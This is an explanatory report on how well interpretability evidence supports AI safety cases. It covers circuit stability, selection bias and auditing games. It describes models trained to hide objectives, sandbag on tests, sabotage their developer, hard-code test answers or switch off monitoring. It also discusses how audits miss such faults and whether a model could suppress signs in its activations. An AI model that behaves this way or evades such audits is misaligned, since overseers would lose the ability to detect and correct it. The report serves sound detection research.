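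A researcher can use any of the accounts if she only wants to predict the output on the inputs she tested, but the choice matters more to a developer who plans to monitor one unit because it lies on the circuit for deception, since an equally good circuit may bypass that unit.

### Circuits that change when researchers repeat the search

Language models are too large for anyone to list every circuit, but researchers can repeat a search and see whether it finds the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. They used a family of automatic methods that estimate the importance of each connection from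 gradients, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the most important connections.

They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched again on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799.

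Changing the method's settings could change the circuit even more. On the year task in one Llama model, two versions of the method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that had only three in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet they matched the full model about equally well, differing from its answer on 19% and 20% of prompts. The lowest overlap on indirect object identification was 0.071, but this result is less informative because neither circuit explained much. Each had fewer than ten connections and disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts.

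Part of the instability comes from the gradient shortcut. When the researchers calculated importance exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the shortcut, it often exceeded the mean. Better methods could remove the extra noise, but the rest seems to reflect real differences in what the model does from prompt to prompt. The overlap measure also treats every connection as equally important, so circuits that look quite different could still share a stable core. The study tested automatic searches, so it doesn't show how stable an account like Wang's would be, where people checked each head by hand.

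Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average circuit in their own study would not meet this standard. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also improves the checks on circuits by supplying confidence bounds for patching and circuit scores.

Reviewers may also have to check whether anyone ran the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 refers to published accounts and describes the indirect-object circuit step by step, with the numbers of individual heads. The answer attributes the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An automated auditor could write an equally fluent account of a circuit that nobody has studied, so the reviewer needs a record of what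 the auditor ablated and what happened.

### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger, commercial model from 2024. They built the circuits from features instead of attention heads. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

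They begin by training a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites activations, while a transcoder imitates what a layer does to them. Its features read the activation x at one layer and help to produce the MLP output y at that layer and every later one:

aˡ = σ(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, with k running from 1 to l

Here a is the list of feature strengths, and σ, E and D have the same roles as in an SAE. The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time on prompts where the original was correct with less than 80% confidence.

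The replacement model is too inaccurate for tracing a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for one prompt at a time. They add an error node wherever its output differs from the original model's, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the original used. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

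Researchers then draw a graph with arrows from each active feature to the later features and outputs it affects. An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they group related features by hand and name the groups.

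Error nodes in the graph mark points where something unexplained contributed to the answer. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and they have no incoming arrows. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

One of the clearest examples uses a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step on this prompt, though they also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

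Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement of when they had learned something and doesn't measure how often an account is correct. The published cases come from the successes, and they call these cases a biased sample. They say that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the diagrams are subjective simplifications. They ran their validation experiments after choosing which cases to pursue, but settled the labels and groups before seeing the results.

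A mechanism's absence from a graph is harder to interpret than its presence. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems and, in about half of them, found features for the planned rhyme that were active before the model began the line. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden plan in a graph faces the same uncertainty.

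### From one prompt to a claim about deployment

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, and a safety case can use them that way. The Dallas example would refute a developer's claim that Haiku writes down every step of its reasoning, because the model worked out "Texas" without writing it.

Claims about how a model will behave in use need much more evidence. Wang and colleagues tried their account on sentences slightly outside the templates. The circuit finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day". The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The account had predicted a real weakness, which counts in its favour, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could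 have found it without the circuit. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account didn't cover, so it was incomplete even for sentences this close to the templates.

Suppose the auditor traces 200 of a model's false status reports, chosen at random from its tests. She gets a satisfying graph for 50, and in 45 of those a feature for an approaching deadline leads to the false statement. The developer could say that deadlines explain 90% of the reports she understood. Among all 200, the true share could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%, because nobody knows what caused the other 150. The reports that are easy to trace may also have simpler causes than the rest. To claim that removing deadlines will prevent most false reports in deployment, the developer should remove deadlines from a new sample of typical deployment prompts and count the false reports that remain.

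## How choosing examples distorts the evidence

The auditor's 45 deadline graphs could all be correct and still mislead the developer, because they come from the quarter of the false reports that she managed to trace, which may not represent the rest. Searching for good examples also makes it more likely that some of them look good only by chance.

### What a long search does to a finding

An auditor who wants a feature for deception usually looks through many candidates and keeps the most convincing. Suppose a feature that has nothing to do with deception has a 1% chance of looking convincing anyway, because its top texts happen to involve lying. If she searches n such features, and each has its chance independently of the others, then

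P(at least one looks convincing) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Irrelevant features searched | Chance of at least one convincing feature | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

Related features often look convincing together, so the real chances of at least one hit would be somewhat lower, but the expected numbers stay the same.

Searching through many features also weakens the evidence from finding a convincing one. Suppose a real deception feature would look convincing 80% of the time, and any other feature 1% of the time. If the auditor picks one feature in advance and checks only that one, a convincing result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.01 = 80, or 19 decibans. If she searches 200, she will find at least one convincing feature 97% of the time when one of them is real, and 87% of the time when none is. The likelihood ratio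 is then only 1.12, or half a deciban, so finding a convincing feature is almost no evidence that a real one exists. The safety case might print the same label and texts whether she checked one feature or searched 200.

### Random cases and chosen cases

Random sampling lets an auditor put a limit on how often a claim fails. Suppose she tests a label on 300 texts drawn at random and finds no counterexample. If the label were wrong for a share p of all texts, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. She can say with 95% confidence that the label is wrong for less than about 1% of texts. For n random cases with no counterexample, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a claim fails less than once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 random cases with no counterexample. A single counterexample among the 300 texts would raise the limit from 1% to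 about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the collection she sampled from, and it assumes that she recognises every counterexample she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%.

If the developer chose the 300 texts, the results put no useful upper limit on the label's error rate. A label that is wrong for half of a collection of 10,000 texts is still right for 5,000, from which the developer could pick 300 good examples.

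### Selection without any intent to mislead

Researchers often choose their best examples because a paper has room for only a few. An auditor with 200 graphs prints the five clearest, and readers take them as typical.

An auditor can also go wrong by stopping when the results look good. Suppose a label is useless, so that it sorts texts correctly half the time. She checks the running total after 10, 20 and 30 texts, and stops and reports success if the label has sorted at least 8, 14 or 20 of them correctly, respectively. At any one of these points, a useless label would reach the threshold only 5 or 6% of the time. Because she gives it three chances, she will accept it 11% of the time, even if she reports every text she tested. Some statistical methods stay valid however often she checks. Stopping early does similar harm to accounts of mechanisms, because once she has found one satisfying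 route from a deadline to a false report, she has little reason to look for a second.

A hypothesis can also fit the cases that suggested it but fail on others. Imagine 1,000 possible descriptions of a text, such as "mentions money" or "has an anxious tone", each true of half of all texts. Each description has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true of all ten of a feature's top texts by accident, so about one of the 1,000 will fit all ten. It would fit about five of ten new texts. This may partly explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most of the sets of top sentences for random directions.

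### Criticism from within the field

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that researchers often assumed without checking that their examples represented the phenomenon they were meant to illustrate. Inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intended or not, and a researcher can read her existing beliefs into the pictures and become more confident in them. She also has to choose which ones to inspect, because nobody can inspect enough to cover all the models, inputs and settings that matter.

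Leavitt and Morcos's best example is a correct finding that misled people. Researchers had found single neurons that responded strongly to one kind of input, including one that tracked whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment. Many people thought such neurons were important to how networks work, but they were a poor guide to the rest of the network. Removing the sentiment neuron barely affected its network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that favour one class, and found that the networks largely didn't need such neurons and sometimes performed better without them.

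Leavitt and Morcos regard "we should find selective neurons" as a weak hypothesis. A strong hypothesis would predict that removing neurons selective for curves reduces accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It would also be paired with an alternative, for example that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, and with a result that would support that alternative. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be most sceptical of the most intuitive results and to show where each example falls in the full distribution.

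Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They cite a dozen works whose results suggest that some methods work well on only a fraction of examples, though they didn't count how many of the works they reviewed cherry-picked. Showcasing successes makes a method look better than it is. It may also steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple parts of a network, since those parts produce the best examples. Räuker, Ho and colleagues want researchers to test methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to state plainly when a method works only in limited cases. They also warn against treating the hypotheses that interpretability methods suggest as conclusions.

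*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that later work on causes and mechanisms comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a fully falsifiable claim about a fault in a model would need to identify a stable component, show that intervening on it has predictable effects, and set clear criteria for failure. Reporting has improved less. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the audit is itself open to selection bias. Two coders then found the same general pattern in a sample of 30 papers, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

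### Safety cases written to confirm safety

A safety case starts from the conclusion its author wants to reach, which makes it hard to avoid selecting evidence that supports it. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009), on the fire aboard a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, gives a serious example. According to the summary in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, all the organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they thought they were only documenting what they already knew.

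Their safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had no such system. They estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, although couplings had leaked 30 times in 1988 and were leaking about once a fortnight by 2006. Earlier flights had also shown that fuel could escape from a valve during air-to-air refuelling and run back into the fuselage. Much of the evidence against the safety case therefore already existed, and they could have found it by asking how the aircraft might catch fire.

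Haddon-Cave called such documents self-fulfilling prophecies. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write this one. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risk rather than assume safety. He wanted to keep them, and described them as invaluable when properly used.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She adds that such evidence can always be produced, even for an unsafe system. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) said that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She prefers prescriptive rules that draw on past accidents.

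Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms, accepted Leveson's point about bias but not her conclusion. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replied that British and Australian regulators rigorously challenge each safety case because of this bias, and that she relied too heavily on Nimrod, a seriously flawed example. They disagreed largely about whether a regulator can supply that challenge. Leveson noted that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Neither Leveson nor Wilkinson had experimental evidence on how well reviewers resist the bias. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, suggested on the same mailing list that someone should test whether reviewers miss more errors when they are told that a system is probably safe.

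Qualitative interpretability evidence is more open to this bias than a record of fuel leaks is. If the texts that most strongly activate a feature are about characters who hide things from their employers, the labels "workplace fiction" and "concealment" both fit, so an auditor who expects a safe model can choose the first and one who expects trouble can choose the second.

Safety case researchers also rely on favorable examples. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, people who propose a way to calculate confidence in a safety case usually support it with an example in which it gives a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.

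### When a chosen example is enough

Chosen examples are useful for generating ideas and for teaching, because neither use requires the example to be typical. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Räuker and colleagues accept showcase results as illustrations. A reader who has never seen a circuit will learn more from one clear account than from many confusing ones picked at random.

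A chosen example can prove that something exists if someone can check it directly. Suppose a reviewer tries 10,000 prompts and the model switches off its own monitoring on one of them. The transcript and system logs show that this happened, and the length of her search matters only for estimating how often the model does it. But if her evidence is a feature that appears to represent concealment, a long search makes an accidental match more likely, so she needs a further test before she can say that the model has a concealment feature.

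### Reducing the effect of selection

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to report how many candidates she searched, including those from layers, prompts and SAEs that she tried and abandoned. If she looked at 200 features in each of ten SAEs, she searched 2,000. If each feature had a 1% chance of being an accidental hit, a reviewer would expect about 20 of them.

Holding out data can restore much of the lost weight. The auditor sets some texts aside before the search and tests each convincing feature on them. In the earlier example with 200 features, she would expect two accidental hits. If each has a 1% chance of passing again, the chance that at least one irrelevant feature passes both tests is about 2%. A real deception feature would pass both 64% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for finding at least one passing feature rises from 1.12 to about 33. Held-out data protects only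 against chance matches, though. A feature for quarrels that looks like deception on one set of office emails will probably look like deception on the next set too, so some of the held-out texts should come from other sources.

For graphs and other findings that take a long time to produce, the auditor can choose cases at random and report all of them, including those she could not explain.

She can also register a dated prediction with a reviewer before running the test. For example, she might predict that removing the feature will cut the number of false reports in 100 new runs from about 40 to below 20, and that removing any one of 200 random features will leave it above 30. This prevents her from changing the threshold or the hypothesis afterwards. She could still choose a prediction that was almost certain to succeed, so the reviewer should ask what result to expect if a rival explanation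 were true.

Finally, someone other than the author should look for counterexamples. The Military Aviation Authority says that safety cases work only if somebody has the skills to challenge them. Leveson's worry about biased reviewers is a reason to give that person a different task from the author's. The developer could pay the reviewer for each false report they find that leaves the "deception" feature inactive, instead of asking whether the monitoring argument is convincing. The cases the reviewer tries would not be a random sample, so a failed search sets no numerical limit on the failure rate. It can still be strong evidence if the reviewer would probably have found a counterexample had one existed, and the developer can estimate that probability by hiding some for the reviewer to find.

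## Tests on models with known hidden faults

Researchers can also hide a fault in a whole model and see whether an auditor finds it. They might train a language model to favour one country's interests in policy discussions, then give it to auditors who know nothing about its training. Researchers call the faulty model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, and they call the exercise an "auditing game".

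Auditing games are the main way to estimate the error rates of an investigation that depends on human judgement. When an auditor reads the features of a new commercial model and reports nothing suspicious, nobody can check her answer, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal. In an auditing game, the organisers plant faults in models and measure her sensitivity by counting how many she finds. To measure her false-alarm rate, they also have to include models without planted faults and not tell her which they are. Both rates describe the whole investigation, including her skill, tools, access to the model and time, so another auditor with the same SAE could have quite different rates.

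### Early tests with trojans

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability methods helped people identify the triggers. They ran 16 saliency methods on images that contained the triggers. A real auditor would not have these images, and even with them the methods often failed to mark the triggers. For methods that produce synthetic images, they showed people the images and asked them to pick the trigger from a list. A fixed set of planted faults leaves less room for cherry-picking, which Casper had criticised in a review with Räuker and colleagues, because everyone can see which faults a method missed.

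### A game with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a game they ran with a language model that had a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to avoid revealing that it did so. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just specific behaviors.

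Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using SAEs, conversation and searches of the training data. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, we can't tell which of the two made the difference. Marks and colleagues had also included the invented documents in the SAEs' own training, which gave the SAEs some help.

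Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. The agent might do worse on a new game, because Anthropic also used this one to develop it.

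In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Simple conversational methods failed to reveal the objective. But an SAE trained only on the original Llama had a feature that was active on the invented documents and where the rebuilt model exploited a bias, such as by writing an unnecessary decimal or urging the user to vote. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific texts, such as chemistry, so an auditor who labelled it from those texts would probably have passed over it. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

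### Internal tools compared with conversation

A game with one model measures how well auditors find one fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained each model in one of two ways not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

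The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools. A "helper" is another model that writes many varied prompts for the auditor.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
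| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all conversational. Internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs made little difference overall for any group of models.

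Interpretability tools did help in one case. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With an SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised this to 14 of 16, and two of the conversational tools raised it to 15 of 16.

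In another case, the planted behaviour was to write a programming test's expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. The SAE produced a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the auditor, Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. A correct label is of little use if the auditor can't work out what to test next. A stronger auditor might have made the connection.

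AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted fault. An auditor who always guessed common faults, such as flattery, would sometimes be right without any evidence. The benchmark is better suited to comparing tools than to estimating how much a flag or a clean result should change a reviewer's mind.

In comparisons of this kind, an internal tool can also get credit for something that a better question would have revealed. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by varying whether the model explains its behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and by giving the conversational and internal methods the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, conversation did at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or absent, methods that use gradients, like some of the heat maps described earlier, did better.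 A model with a hidden goal might give misleading explanations, and a safety case has to allow for that. An internal tool could therefore be worth having even if it does worse than conversation on models that explain themselves truthfully.

### An audit that flagged every sound model

A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which sandbagged. The organisers allowed the other three to have odd but harmless habits. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, question the models and run probes on their activations.

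The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three sound ones, and the only model they recommended for release was the sandbagging model they had missed. In this small sample, they flagged sound models at twice the rate of sandbagging ones. If the organisers had left out the sound models, the test would have shown the auditors' 50% sensitivity but none of their false alarms.

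The probes did better than the transcripts. They indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. They found some promise in the SAEs but caution that success at that stage is not strong evidence that a method would have worked during the game. They also decline to estimate error rates from so few models and a single team of auditors.

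### SAEs against simple probes

Probes are an obvious rival to SAEs when an auditor already knows what she is looking for. A linear probe computes

s = w · x + c

from an activation x and flags the input if s is above zero. Researchers choose w and c using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. SAE training uses no such labels, so there may be no feature that matches the concept.

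In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Both had to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training examples. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fully fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

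For the developer who wants to monitor lies, a probe is probably a better choice than a "deception" feature, provided that someone can collect enough examples of lies. The probe's hit and false alarm rates can also be measured on labelled data, so its evidence is quantitative from the start. The comparison is less relevant to searching for a fault that nobody has thought of, because there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

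### Anthropic's own exercises

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, lists four exercises in support of its auditing methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for the later Claude Mythos Preview, adds one more. Most of them tested conversation and the reading of transcripts:

| Models audited | Result | Did the audit use interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
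| Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective described above | Three of four teams found it | Yes, with other methods |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten quirks, one at a time | Automated audit found 7 of 10 | No |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 from a realistic but flawed training process | Automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models | No |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that openly sabotaged Anthropic, and two sound ones | A person and an automated auditor classified all five correctly | No |
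| A later model that put flaws into code | Audit missed it | Not specified |

Anthropic concluded from the first four exercises that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours studied, at least in weaker models. That conclusion is fair for behavioural audits, but the results can't show how often an auditor who reads features would find a hidden goal, because only the first exercise used interpretability, and it involved one planted objective.

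The result of 7 out of 10 is the closest thing to a detection rate, but ten quirks is a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. With the 1% starting risk and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, a clean result from this audit could leave a risk anywhere from 0.07% to 0.73%. Even this range assumes that the ten quirks were a random sample of the faults that matter, but Anthropic chose them.

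The quirks also came from instructions in the prompt, not from training. Anthropic's risk report says the audit found them without human participation, but Anthropic's earlier account says the agent produces many possibly concerning transcripts that a person must review. One of the three quirks the audit missed was a form of deliberate underperformance that looked like ordinary weakness, and Anthropic considers it relevant to the risks in its report.

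The saboteur exercise shows how much an audit can depend on the person reading the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an automated auditor that produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. A researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

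Finding three out of three saboteurs is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 37%, since at that rate an auditor would still find all three about 5% of the time. Raising no false alarms on two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, and expect models that sabotage only in subtle ways to be much harder to catch.

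In the later exercise, the planted behaviour did not occur in the situations that Anthropic's audit covered, although Anthropic's separate monitoring did flag the model. Anthropic accepts that its audits may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations they cover. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere. One missed model is not enough to estimate how often audits fail. The update also says that auditing detected the misaligned models in all earlier exercises, but a footnote to that sentence records the three missed quirks.

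### From planted faults to natural ones

A developer who cites one of these detection rates assumes that a fault in its own model would be about as easy to find as the planted ones, but there are reasons to expect it to be harder. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of its activations in a readable way. A fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out. A planted fault may also be more consistent than a natural one, which would give an auditor more chances to notice it.

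Natural faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers often try to make auditing games difficult, and Taylor and colleagues note that models directly trained to have a fault may be harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident. For example, a model that works out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning.

The method of planting alone can change the result a good deal. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If a share w of natural faults were like those in the easiest group, and the rest like those in the hardest, the expected sensitivity would be

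w × 51.3% + (1 − w) × 22.2%

Nobody knows w, so the figure could be anywhere between the two, and natural faults may resemble neither group. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied this dependence with four internal methods. It ranked training methods by how readable their models are and found that the ranking often changes with the type of fault, the interpretability method and the architecture, so a developer can't correct for the problem by finding out once which kind of planted fault is hardest.

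A tool's value also depends on the fault it is used to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, age and gender in models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped an automated auditor find the racial biases, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age, lowering its recovery score by 0.21. Conversation worked better on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). A developer that tested its audit only on racial biases would have overestimated how much steering helps to find the others.

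*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether an improvement on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The most direct way to find out is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In the CHIVE project, researchers in a programme run by Anthropic collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and changed the prompts to see what caused them. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This result is about explaining behaviour that someone has already noticed. The tools might still help an auditor notice a hidden goal in the first place.

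Outside reviewers sometimes find natural faults that an audit missed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the alignment assessment had not caught. Such cases show that the assessment's sensitivity to minor faults is below 100%, but they can't be used to estimate it, because nobody knows how many natural faults the model has.

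The models in these games are also weaker than the ones developers now want to release. Anthropic says its most capable models are the most likely to be able to evade detection, and it had not fully repeated its exercises on stronger models or with its newest tools. Auditors can use stronger models too, so audits could become more or less sensitive.

Running more audits of the same models doesn't solve the problem of small samples. In AuditBench, the auditor made 896 attempts with each set of tools, which is enough to measure its average success on these 56 models quite precisely. But there were only 14 behaviours, and its success varied greatly between them. Using chat alone, the auditor found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. Its overall rate of 35.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often it would find a behaviour outside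 this set, and an even poorer guide to how often it would find a goal that a model had acquired by accident.

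## How developers and reviewers have used this evidence

Nobody has measured how often people searching a new commercial model's internals would detect a hidden goal. Developers publish risk assessments anyway, using judgement in place of a measured detection rate. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, so readers can compare Anthropic's conclusions with those an outside reviewer drew from the same evidence.

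### A sketch from 2024

In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, published sketches of three safety cases for models that might be able to sabotage their developer's work. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, one on AI control (safeguards that should hold even if the model is hostile), and one on the incentives that training gives a model. Grosse stressed that the sketches were not an official plan, and wrote that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

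A safety case based on interpretability tries to show that a model isn't planning sabotage because its activations contain no sign of such a plan. This works only if three things are true:

1. A plan for sabotage would leave a sign that researchers can recognise.
2. Researchers look for the sign on inputs where the model would have a reason to plan sabotage.
3. The model can't suppress or disguise the sign.

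On the third point, Grosse argued that a model would need implausibly strong abilities to manipulate its own activations if training had never given it a signal for doing so. A developer who uses this argument must therefore avoid training the model against the measurements that the safety case will cite. Grosse conceded that a real safety case would have to justify the claim, and that how to do this wasn't yet clear. Researchers could begin by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models do this better.

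Grosse also proposed testing the whole method with a game. One team would train a model to misbehave in a specific context without triggering the tests, and another team would try to catch it. Enough rounds would give a detection rate for the entire safety case. The auditing games played since have involved few planted faults, and in most of them interpretability was one of several tools or was not used.

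### Several person-weeks of looking

Anthropic tried out a full risk assessment in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main concern was that the evaluations could miss "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

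In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in early 2026, Anthropic made three claims to support its view that the model has no dangerous hidden goals:

- **Claim 1:** its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with such goals.
- **Claim 2:** its alignment assessment found no evidence of them.
- **Claim 3:** the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

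A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to reason secretly or carry out long plans, supports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic does not think any of the first three claims is enough on its own.

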